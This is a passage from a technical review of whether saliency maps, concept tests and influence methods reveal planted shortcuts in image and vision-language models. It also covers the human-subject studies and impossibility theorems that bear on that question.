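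Some maps barely changed. A later review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, and it tends to draw crisp outlines of whatever is in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues compared their findings to edge detection, which needs neither a model nor training data. Someone who sees the outline of a bird may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, although a network with random weights would have produced much the same outline.

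Passing the check is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong thing. Failing it is not conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, the maps of a trained and a random network may both cover it because there is little else to mark. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps marked the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the check.

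### Tags, stripes and blur

Each network in the 2021 test had a legitimate task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, instead trained models to rely on something they shouldn't. They were concerned about an engineer who receives a finished model without knowing it has a defect.

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming one of ten dog breeds. They added a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the images of one class in each task. For example, the tag "MGH" appeared on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They call the tag and the stripes visible and the blur non-visible, because a person could easily miss the blur.

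To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they calculated a spurious score:

spurious score = P(the model predicts class j with the signal | it predicted another class without it)

Here j is the class that had the signal in training. Suppose a model assigns 1,000 untagged X-rays to the other age groups. If pasting the tag onto them makes it assign 900 of them to the pre-puberty group, its score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. They left models in between out of the comparison, so the results concern models that either depend heavily on a signal or hardly respond to it.

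Their three measures of an explanation differ in which model sees which image.

| Measure | Map being tested | What they compare it with | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model, image with the signal | An ideal map that marks only the signal | The map can confirm a shortcut that the user already suspects |
| Cause for concern | Spurious model, image without the signal | Normal model, same image | The map gives the user no reason to become suspicious |
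| False alarm | Normal model, image with the signal | Spurious model, same image | The map can make a sound model look defective |

They measured the similarity of two maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares them window by window:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

In each window, μ is a map's average value, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two maps. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

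The experiments tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation behaved differently from the other three, so the table lists it separately.

| Task and measure | Tag, other three methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, other three methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
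|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Hands, cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Hands, false alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |
| Knees, known signal | 0.47–0.51 | 0.76 | 0.13–0.18 | 0.31 |
| Knees, cause for concern | 0.32–0.35 | 0.66 | 0.22–0.27 | 0.67 |
| Knees, false alarm | 0.45–0.47 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.38 | 0.58 |
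| Dogs, known signal | 0.71–0.79 | 0.88 | 0.29–0.31 | 0.35 |
| Dogs, cause for concern | 0.39–0.42 | 0.64 | 0.33–0.38 | 0.71 |
| Dogs, false alarm | 0.59–0.68 | 0.73 | 0.47–0.56 | 0.73 |

When the image contained the tag and the model relied on it, the maps marked it fairly well. They did much worse with blur. (An appendix table reports values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on a measure it labels "SISM-GT". The name suggests the same comparison with the ideal map, in which case the two tables are hard to reconcile.)

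Guided Backpropagation was the best method at marking a known tag, but it also had the highest false-alarm values. A tag has sharp edges, and a method that outlines everything will outline the tag whether or not the model uses it. The other methods also produced false alarms. In a variant of the false-alarm measure, Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal model's map with the ideal map of a tag. With plain gradients on dog images, the similarity was 0.76, slightly higher than the 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag, so a user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model depended on it. With Integrated Gradients on hand images, the normal model scored lower than the model that relied on the tag, as it should, at 0.46 against 0.67.

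The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't expose an unknown shortcut. Yet most of the values lie between 0.2 and 0.4, so by their own rule the spurious and normal models' maps look quite different, even on images without the signal. The difference might come from the shortcut or from chance, since two normal networks that start from different random weights could also produce different maps. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models per condition and could have compared the normal ones with each other, but their tables don't include that comparison.

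SSIM may also distort the comparison between tag and blur. When both windows are nearly blank, C₁ and C₂ dominate the formula and the score approaches 1. The ideal map for a tag is blank almost everywhere, and Adebayo and colleagues mention that their maps of hand X-rays were faint. A faint map could score reasonably well for the tag because it leaves most of the image unmarked, but it would match the ideal map for blur poorly, since that map covers the whole background. Some of the drop from 0.65 to 0.20 could therefore reflect the size of the marked area instead of how visible the signal is.

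### Testing a named concept

Adebayo and colleagues also tried TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a 2018 method that measures how much a model's prediction of a class depends on a concept the user chooses.

To test for the tag, the user collects images with and without tags and records how a layer of the network responds to each. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of responses, and its weights give a direction in the layer that represents "tag". Next, the user computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's responses and takes its dot product with this direction. If the result is positive, a small step towards "tag" raises the class score. The TCAV score is usually the proportion of a class's images with a positive result.

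Besides the planted signals, Adebayo and colleagues defined six medical concepts for the hand X-rays: three sets of finger joints, the two bones of the forearm, and the wrist. A radiologist annotated 325 images for each concept. The scores of the spurious models differed significantly from those of the normal ones when the team tested specifically for the tag or the stripes, but not when they tested for blur. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the saliency maps.

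But when the researchers looked only at the medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models for any of the three signals. A user who tested the joints and the wrist but never thought of the tag would have had no warning. The scores may still differ, particularly since so few concepts were tested, but a user would see the same scores as the researchers did. Software that proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments helped little. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for stripes or blur.

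The third type of explanation ranks training images by how much they influenced a prediction. For an X-ray with a tag, a spurious model's most influential training images tended to have tags too. Someone would still have to choose a tagged X-ray and notice what the images had in common. A popular quality score for such rankings is the proportion of top images from the same class as the test image. This score improved for the spurious models because the tagged images all belonged to one class.

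All these measurements concern the explanations and not the people who read them, whom the same paper tested in a separate study.

### A classifier in place of a user

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They trained a second classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a clean model. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, so 50% means the explanations contained nothing it could use.

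The idea comes from information theory. If half of the explanations come from spurious models, the lowest loss a classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

minimum loss = 1 − D(spurious, clean)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same range of explanations and 1 if the two ranges never overlap. In practice, the classifiers weren't good enough for their loss to estimate D reliably, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

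The models named shapes in two collections of simple artificial images, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted signals were a square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each signal, 100 spurious and 100 clean models were trained from different starting weights. The classifier was trained on Integrated Gradients heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and tested on heatmaps from the remaining 30 of each.

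| Signal | Heatmaps, dSprites | Heatmaps, 3dshapes | Influential training images, dSprites | Influential training images, 3dshapes | Extracted concepts, dSprites | Extracted concepts, 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 100% | 88.7% | 67.5% | 71.5% | 59.5% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 99.6% | 88.1% | 86.7% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 98.7% | 79.5% | 70.3% | 74.4% | 56.9% |

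Every score is above 50%. On 3dshapes, the models could be identified from their heatmaps with at least 98% accuracy, even on images that contained no planted signal and belonged to a class never paired with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the heatmaps that would have let a person identify the models.

The two papers disagree because they measure different kinds of difference. SSIM measures how alike two maps look on average, so a small shift that occurs in every map lowers it very little. A trained classifier can easily detect such a shift because it can use any regular difference between the two groups, however faint. Cardozo and colleagues also calculated the older measures for their 3dshapes heatmaps, and the cause-for-concern values were between 0.81 and 0.85. By the rule of thumb for SSIM, the spurious and clean models' maps were highly similar, but the classifier separated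 them almost perfectly.

They also exposed a weakness in SSIM by testing invented explanations. On the known-signal measure, a heatmap method that always marked the right thing scored 1.00, but one that produced pure noise still scored 0.97. On their own measure, the ideal method scored 82% and the noise 51%. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated the SSIM of two random images at less than 0.00023. The chance level therefore varies greatly with how researchers generate and scale the maps, so it is unsafe to use one rule of thumb for all SSIM scores.

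The favourable result doesn't help the engineer much, however, because she has one suspect model rather than 140 models with known defects. The classifier had also learned from models with the same planted signal that it later had to detect, so the shortcut was unknown only in the sense that nobody told the classifier where to look. A practical detector would have to recognise kinds of shortcut it had never encountered. The spurious and clean models also learned from different images, so the classifier may have detected some other trace of the training set rather than the dependence on the shortcut. That would explain why it succeeded on unrelated classes. The scores show that the heatmaps contain some information about an unknown shortcut, but not whether anyone could use it.

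### Training a model to have better maps

If a map reveals that a model relies on the background, an obvious next step is to train the model until the map moves to the object. This is called explanation-guided learning. The usual version adds a second term to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation loss is high when the map disagrees with a human reference, and λ sets the weight of this loss. The hope is that a model trained to show the right reasons will also use them. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested this with planted shortcuts.

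Dembinsky and colleagues used images of an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST placed on a photograph from CIFAR-10. The model had to sort the clothing into one of ten classes. The shortcut was a coloured square in the upper-left corner, the type of background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole image. Each dataset had 20,000 training images, and the shortcut matched the clothing's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of them. One test set kept this correlation. In the other, the shortcut was random, so it matched 10% of the time. They report mainly on ResNet18, a small convolutional network, and say that results for a pretrained vision transformer were similar overall, with less room for improvement.

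They compared four training objectives. Two of them use the outline of the clothing to alter the training images:

- Sufficiency also trains the model to name the clothing when everything else is replaced by a neutral background.
- Uncertainty covers the clothing and trains the model to spread its prediction evenly over the ten classes.

The other two leave the images alone and act on the model's gradient map:

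- Invariance penalises the saliency that falls outside the clothing.
- Alignment rewards similarity between the map and the outline.

Dembinsky and colleagues evaluated the resulting models on four criteria. They measured robustness as accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts. To measure reliance, they showed the model only the clothing, then only the shortcut, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. A model that named 70% of the items from the clothing alone and 40% from the shortcut alone would score 30 points. For plausibility, they calculated what they call Importance Mass, the proportion of total saliency that falls inside the outline. This is the same idea as saliency coverage, but with continuous scores instead of a threshold.

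The last axis was faithfulness. They replaced parts of the image step by step, once starting with the parts that the map scored highest and once starting with the lowest, and recorded whether the prediction stayed the same:

DDS = Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Lᵢ is 1 if the prediction has not changed during the first i steps of removing the least important parts, and 0 otherwise. Mᵢ is defined the same way for removing the most important parts. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change early when the most important parts are removed first and late when the least important parts are. The cubed factor gives the early steps more weight.

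| Objective | Robustness | Reliance on the clothing | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clearest gains, for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds | Clearest gains, for the same shortcuts | Modest gains | Often fell |
| Uncertainty | Rarely improved | Inconsistent | No consistent gain | No clear pattern |
| Invariance and Alignment | Small, inconsistent gains | Small, inconsistent gains | Clearest gains | Some gains for gradient-based maps |

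On average, penalising the map raised the saliency on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but it raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These accuracy gains, including the 1.6 points, are probably overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ for each of the four objectives by its accuracy on the same random-shortcut test set that they used to report the gains.

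Sufficiency worked best when the shortcut and the clothing were in different parts of the image. Keeping only the clothing removes a coloured square completely, but it doesn't remove a colour cast, since the clothing is tinted too. The gains for colour casts were weaker and less regular.

Dembinsky and colleagues used six explanation methods to check whether the larger rise in plausibility reflected a real change in the models. Importance Mass rose clearly for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which resemble the maps used in training. It rose less, and less consistently, for LIME, SHAP and a method that covers patches of the image. If the models had switched from the background to the clothing, these methods should have shown a clear rise too.

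A model could reduce a gradient penalty while still relying on the penalised feature, because a gradient can be zero for a feature that the output depends on, as Sundararajan and colleagues' single-input network illustrated. For example, the model could learn to respond to the coloured square in an all-or-nothing way, so that small changes to the square had no effect but its presence still decided the label. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

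They compare the result to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. Agreement with a human reference can be a reasonable clue about a model whose training ignored its maps, but after training that rewards this agreement, a high score mostly shows that the training succeeded in changing the map. Selecting the best of many models by their overlap scores is a milder form of optimisation, with some of the same risk. The problem does not affect every use of human references, because Sufficiency used the same outlines and did change how the models behaved.

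Faithfulness scores did not show which models were better either. With the background shortcut at 95%, Sufficiency improved accuracy and increased reliance on the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six methods. When a model depends almost entirely on a coloured square, it is easy to explain, and an accurate map of it will be highly faithful but completely implausible. A model that has partly shifted to the clothing depends on several things, so its map can understate or overstate the shift.

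### Rewarding a vision-language model

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also used a saliency-map reward, to train models that answer questions about images. It trained two small open models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, to write out their reasoning before answering. Training began with about 273,000 worked examples and continued with 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the image needed for the answer. In this second stage, each model wrote eight responses per question, and the training reinforced those with above-average rewards. The reward had three parts: one for a correct answer, one for the right format, and one equal to the proportion of saliency inside the box, which is the same formula as Importance Mass.

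The proportion of saliency inside the box rose from 19.3% in the original 7-billion-parameter model to 30.1% after training. The same kind of training without the saliency reward reached 25.3%, so only part of the rise came from that reward. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, overlap with the box measures plausibility, although Gong and colleagues treat it as a sign of faithful reasoning. The training also rewarded this overlap, so an increase was to be expected even if the model had learned only to produce better-looking maps.

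Gong and colleagues tested their saliency method by deleting the highest-scoring pixels, which reduced the likelihood of the model's original caption more than deleting the pixels chosen by six other methods. But they ran this test on the 3-billion-parameter base model, before training could reward it for changing its maps. The method also counts only the direct contribution of each part of the image through the attention layers, so a trained model could keep using the background through indirect routes without losing reward.

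The model with the saliency reward was also more accurate, scoring 1.5 points higher on average across nine benchmarks than the one without it. These benchmarks don't involve saliency maps, so the model's answers did improve in some way. A version trained on the saliency reward alone came within 0.6 points of the full system, although its reward never depended on whether an answer was right. This is good evidence that the reward is useful for training, but not that the model now bases its answers on the boxed region. Testing that would require covering the region, or everything outside it, and comparing the answers before and after training. The main experiments don't include this test or a planted shortcut.

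### Shortcuts between words and images

A model that reads a question and looks at an image can also take shortcuts that neither the text nor the image would reveal alone. For example, when asked how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle, it might count all the red squares. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) planted this shortcut.

They generated grids of coloured shapes with questions about them, and trained two copies of the same network, MDETR. In the shortcut dataset, every red square was to the left of the blue circle, so counting all the red squares always gave the right answer. In the other dataset, some red squares were not to the left of the circle, so a model had to take their position into account. For questions with two or three reference objects, the generator added shapes that would mislead a model that ignored any one of those objects.

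The first model answered every question in the shortcut dataset correctly but only 49% in the other dataset. There, its accuracy was 8% on the hardest questions with two reference objects but still 100% on questions that didn't mention position, such as whether there is a red circle. This is strong evidence that it had learned to ignore position.

The explanations hardly distinguished the two models. Belsare and colleagues measured the proportion of saliency that fell on the objects relevant to the question, again using the formula behind Importance Mass. MultiViz gave about 0.44 for both models. MultiSHAP made the defective model look better, giving 0.69 for the model with the shortcut and 0.62 for the one that used positions. If each model was scored on its own dataset, the images may account for some of this difference, since the shortcut dataset had no stray red squares that a saliency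 map could highlight.

EMAP, which estimates how much a prediction depends on combining text and image, attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictions to such combinations. This is partly reasonable, because the model still had to match the words "red square" to the image. For the model that used positions, Belsare and colleagues expected the estimate to rise as questions involved more reference objects. Instead, it fell from 0.82 with one object to 0.67 with three, and the estimate from a similar method, InterSHAP, fell from 0.92 to 0.63.

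Belsare and colleagues may be too strict in one respect. They call an explanation unfaithful if it marks any object that is neither a target nor a reference point, on the grounds that changing such an object would not change the right answer. But a model that counts the red squares on the left has to examine the ones on the right to exclude them, and moving one of those to the left would change the right answer. The researchers count it as a failure when MultiSHAP marks these squares, but the marks may reflect a step in correct reasoning. Because the researchers control the images, they know what the right answer depends on, but they don't know from this how a network arrives at it.

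### How planted shortcuts differ from natural ones

Every experiment of this kind simplifies real confounding, as Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge of their own images. A planted tag looks identical each time, stays within a known area, and predicts one class almost perfectly. Natural shortcuts are messier. In ImageNet, bird feeders and the hummingbirds themselves are both clues to the label, and researchers can't add gender to a face as they would a tag and then recalculate the prediction.

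The cut-offs sharpen the contrast. Adebayo and colleagues studied models that switched to the planted class more than 85% of the time. The network that used padding as a secondary clue to aeroplanes might well have fallen between "normal" and "spurious" and been left out of such an experiment.

Failures on planted shortcuts are therefore more informative than successes. If a method misses a signal that decides nearly every prediction, there is little reason to trust it to find a weaker one. A text tag in the corner of an X-ray is easy to find, so a method that finds one may still miss a difference between two hospitals' scanners.

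## Whether people can spot shortcuts from explanations

People can miss evidence of a shortcut in a saliency map. In the experiment by Cardozo and colleagues, a trained classifier found differences that the researchers couldn't see. People can also infer reasoning that the model didn't use. Suppose a model relies on a hospital tag, and its map highlights the tag and a few finger joints. A radiologist may conclude that the model examines the joints because she would examine them herself.

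Researchers can't detect either mistake by measuring the maps alone, so they have to show explanations to people and record what those people conclude. They need models with known behaviour and also a comparison group that sees only the predictions, because a model's errors alone can make people suspicious of it.

### Rating models for deployment

Adebayo and colleagues measured the maps and also ran such a study with 200 participants. The participants assessed dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted signal. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and warned only one about possible spurious signals.

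The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Spurious model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people who had received no warning. However, these people's median rating of a spurious model was 3 with any of the three explanations and 4 with none, and the researchers mark all three lower ratings as statistically significant. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate rather than reject the model, since 3 is the middle of the scale. The influential training images also lowered the rating of the normal model to 3, so these images may simply have made people more doubtful in general.

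Among participants who had been warned, only those given TCAV scores rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2. Adebayo and colleagues say that TCAV worked for visible signals, but the published medians combine all the signals. They report medians, significance markers and a box plot, but no effect sizes.

With TCAV, the warning lowered the rating of the spurious model from 3 to 2, but it also lowered the rating of the normal model from 4 to 3. The gap stayed at one point, so the warning may have made people more suspicious of every model instead of better at telling them apart. SmoothGrad produced the same gap in both groups.

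A one-point gap could also be partly chance. Participants who had received a warning but no explanation preferred the spurious model to the normal one, by a median of 4 to 3. A few people can shift a median on a five-point scale by a whole point. If 51 out of 100 people choose 4 and the rest choose 3, the median is 4, but it drops to 3 if two of the 51 switch to 3.

Adebayo and colleagues describe the study as a test of explanations as practitioners use them, but only 51 of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners. Another 50 reported major familiarity with the subject, 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none. The results therefore apply more to a mixed audience than to the engineers the researchers had in mind.

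Each rating also reflects whether a person noticed the shortcut and how much they thought it mattered. Someone could see that a map marks a tag and still choose 3 because the model named every breed correctly. An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), found that people failed to identify defective models from saliency maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

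*Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) describes a study that asked people whether they would recommend selling a model to customers, and why. Participants first saw maps from one of three saliency methods. They could say that the predicted breeds were right or wrong, or that the map did or didn't highlight the part of the image they expected. The reasons about the map are based on how plausible it looked, so they don't protect against an unfaithful map.

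### Choosing between a picture and its caption

A narrower question makes it easier to tell whether people have understood a map. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced TCAV, asked people whether a network relied more on a photograph or on a caption printed on it. They trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers, using captions that always named the object in one version of the training data and were random words in another. To find out what each network relied on, the researchers measured its accuracy on images without captions. On cabs, the networks remained accurate whichever captions they had trained with, so they must have relied mainly on the photograph.

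Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, then looked at maps from one of these two networks. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of the three objects and two saliency methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker saw four images with their maps and rated the importance of the photograph and the caption on 10-point scales, and their confidence on a 5-point scale.

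People using the maps identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fifty people did six tasks each, so the margin of error on these 300 judgements is about 6 percentage points if the judgements are independent, and wider if each person's answers resemble one another. The maps may have helped a little, but most people couldn't read them correctly.

The workers did badly even in the easiest case. When the captions were random words, they saw no significant difference in importance between the photograph of a cab and its caption. When the captions were always right, they thought the caption mattered more, although the network relied more on the photograph. They were also very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so a developer couldn't use their confidence to filter out the misreadings.

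Some of the errors must come from the saliency maps, because whenever one saliency method led people to the right answer, the other did not, even though both described the same network and object. The experiment tested the maps and their readers together, so a score of 52% can't show how much each contributed to the errors.

Kim and colleagues present TCAV as the better alternative because its scores closely matched what the networks relied on. But they compared the scores with the known answer and didn't ask anyone to interpret them. The later deployment study gave TCAV scores to people, who rejected a spurious model only after a warning.

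### Which maps people accept

People's judgments of whether a map fits an object also differ from overlap scores. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied these judgments with 90 participants, mostly laypeople, using Grad-CAM maps of ImageNet photographs. They used Shared Interest scores to choose three kinds of imperfect map. Overshooting maps had high ground truth coverage and low saliency coverage, so they covered the object and a lot of background. Maps that fell short had the opposite scores, and the remaining maps had middling scores on both.

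Each participant judged 60 maps. They saw nine versions of each map, differing only in display settings such as the cut-off for which pixels to show, and selected the versions that captured the object well. A third of the participants saw heatmaps, a third contour lines and a third binary masks, which show each pixel as either important or not.

On average, participants accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map overshot the object and 2.41 when it fell short. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people are more forgiving of a poor fit as long as the map covers the object. That is probably true, but the count doesn't measure only forgiveness, because some of the nine versions used a strict cut-off, which can trim an overshooting map until it fits the object quite well.

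This leniency is a problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because if a model relies on both the object and the background, a faithful method would produce a map that covers the object and some background. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, at first overlooked the padding in the aeroplane maps. By contrast, a map that covers only part of the object may still mark the part that a person would use.

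Participants also preferred maps that were close to binary, with a compact bright area against a dark background. This preference was strongest for overshooting maps. People may therefore be less suspicious of a tidy map that includes some background than of a messy one, although tidiness doesn't indicate whether the model relies on the right features.

Although people preferred near-binary maps, they were less accepting of binary masks when a map overshot. Those who saw the map as a mask accepted only 2.63 versions on average, compared with 3.90 for heatmaps and 4.24 for contours. One participant accepted six heatmap versions of a map of a polar bear, while another accepted only three versions of the same map as a mask. The person viewing the heatmap could dismiss the dimmer areas as unimportant. A mask might therefore be better for finding a weak shortcut in those areas, but Zhao and colleagues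 asked people only about the fit with the object, not about the model.

### Where explanations have helped

The clearest success comes from an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues in their 2016 paper on LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the LIME explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

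The conditions were close to ideal for spotting the shortcut. Snow is easy to see and name, it fills much of the picture, and both mistakes pointed to it. Almost half of the students had thought of it before they saw an explanation. The study also had no group that looked at the predictions a second time without explanations, and no sound classifier to test whether students would have lost trust in that one too. Still, the number of students who mentioned snow doubled, which is hard to explain by a second look alone.

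Larger studies have often used other tasks, with more mixed results. In a large 2021 study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, participants saw an image, a prediction and a heatmap and decided whether the prediction was correct. The heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. In a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. Neither task is quite the same as finding a shortcut. For example, someone who is very good at catching wrong predictions could still miss a shortcut that has so far produced only correct ones.

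Some failures occur even when the explanation is faithful. Adebayo and colleagues also describe a 2018 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people saw the coefficients of a linear model that predicted house prices. These coefficients are the model's actual decision rule, so the explanation was perfectly faithful, but people still found it hard to notice the model's mistakes.

The steps needed to find a shortcut with a saliency map help explain these results. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the reader must usually look at an image with the spurious feature, ask for the map of the class that the feature predicts, and notice that the model relies on the feature. If a tag predicts the pre-puberty class, a map of the evidence for late puberty may not mark the tag even on an X-ray that has one. Otherwise, the reader must notice something wrong with the map of an image without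 the tag, which is much harder. The reader must also know enough about the task to see that the feature doesn't belong.

The students in the wolf experiment were given most of what they needed to spot the shortcut. They saw pictures with snow, the explanations concerned the predicted class, and anyone can tell that snow doesn't make a dog a wolf. An engineer with an unfamiliar model first has to find the right images or, with TCAV, think of the right concept. This may be why the one clear rejection in the deployment study came from people who had both TCAV scores and a warning.

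### What sorting changes for the reader

Sorting or clustering the maps can help people find the images that reveal a shortcut. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC have the source tag, so someone who looked at ten of these at random would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only 1% had the tag, the chance would be about 10% with ten photographs and 63% with 100. A display that groups the affected images spares people this search, provided that the maps mark the tag.

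People still have to interpret the maps after Shared Interest sorts the images. The leniency that Zhao and colleagues found is a particular concern for the context-dependent pattern, where the maps extend beyond the object. Sorting will group these images, but people may look through them and approve most of the maps.

Seeing many similar maps together could counteract this leniency. A patch of marked background is harder to dismiss when it appears in 40 images than in one, as the dermatologist's reaction to the melanoma model suggests. The name of a pattern may also work as a mild warning, since "sufficient context" draws attention to the surroundings. The deployment study gives some reason for caution, because a much more explicit warning didn't lead people with SmoothGrad maps to reject the spurious models, and it made people with TCAV scores more critical of the normal models too.

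The arrangement of the maps can influence people's judgements. In early trials, Zhao and colleagues showed one version of a map at a time, but the answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order, so they switched to a grid of nine. A sorted display changes both the order of the maps and which maps appear next to each other, so it could change how people judge the same map.

None of these experiments compared sorted with unsorted inspection. In a controlled trial, researchers would need to show both groups the same number of maps and record whether each participant saw an image containing the shortcut. If the sorted group did better only because more of its members saw such an image, sorting would have helped them find relevant images but not interpret the maps.

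## What can be proved about inferring behaviour from saliency

Some of the mistakes in these experiments came from the people reading the maps. But even a perfect reader could not always tell from a map how a model behaves, because two models that behave differently can have identical maps. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some common questions about a model, maps from a large group of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can be no better than a random guess.

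### Completeness and linearity

The theorems apply to saliency methods with two properties. Let f be the model's output, x the input, b the baseline and φⱼ the score of feature j. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(b)

SHAP usually replaces f(b) with the average output over many inputs. A method is linear if adding two models' outputs adds their scores, and multiplying a model's output by a number multiplies its scores by that number. For example, if a developer averages the outputs of two networks, a linear method's map of the combined model is the average of their maps.

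Both properties are attractive. Completeness makes each score a share of the output, so a user can say that one word contributed 0.3 of a total of 0.9. Integrated Gradients achieves this with the formula

φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + t(x − b)) dt

where t goes from 0 to 1 as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x. With a single feature, the integral adds up every slope along the way, and the result is simply f(x) − f(b). Any rises and falls in between cancel out.

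Suppose a model's score for "horse" depends only on the size of a watermark. The usual size is 1, and the baseline is 0, meaning no watermark. Here are four possible models.

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Attribution | Slope at 1 | Score if the watermark shrinks by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: the smaller of 2x and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rising: x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Falling: 4x − 3x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1.17 |
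| Steep: 4x² − 4x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −0.36 |

Under completeness, the flat, rising and falling models must have the same attribution, even though a slightly smaller watermark would leave the flat model's score unchanged, lower the rising model's and raise the falling model's. The steep model is the most sensitive to a small change in watermark size, but its attribution is zero.

The attributions do correctly describe what would happen if the watermark disappeared. When a model has more than one feature, attributions can be wrong even about the effect of removing one. The earlier example was a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. For inputs of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients assigns the 3 an attribution of zero, yet replacing the 3 with its baseline of 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

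### The user's question as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test, in which the user has to choose between two claims about the model. For the watermark, these could be:

- H₀: a slight change in its size leaves the score unchanged
- H₁: a slight change in its size changes the score

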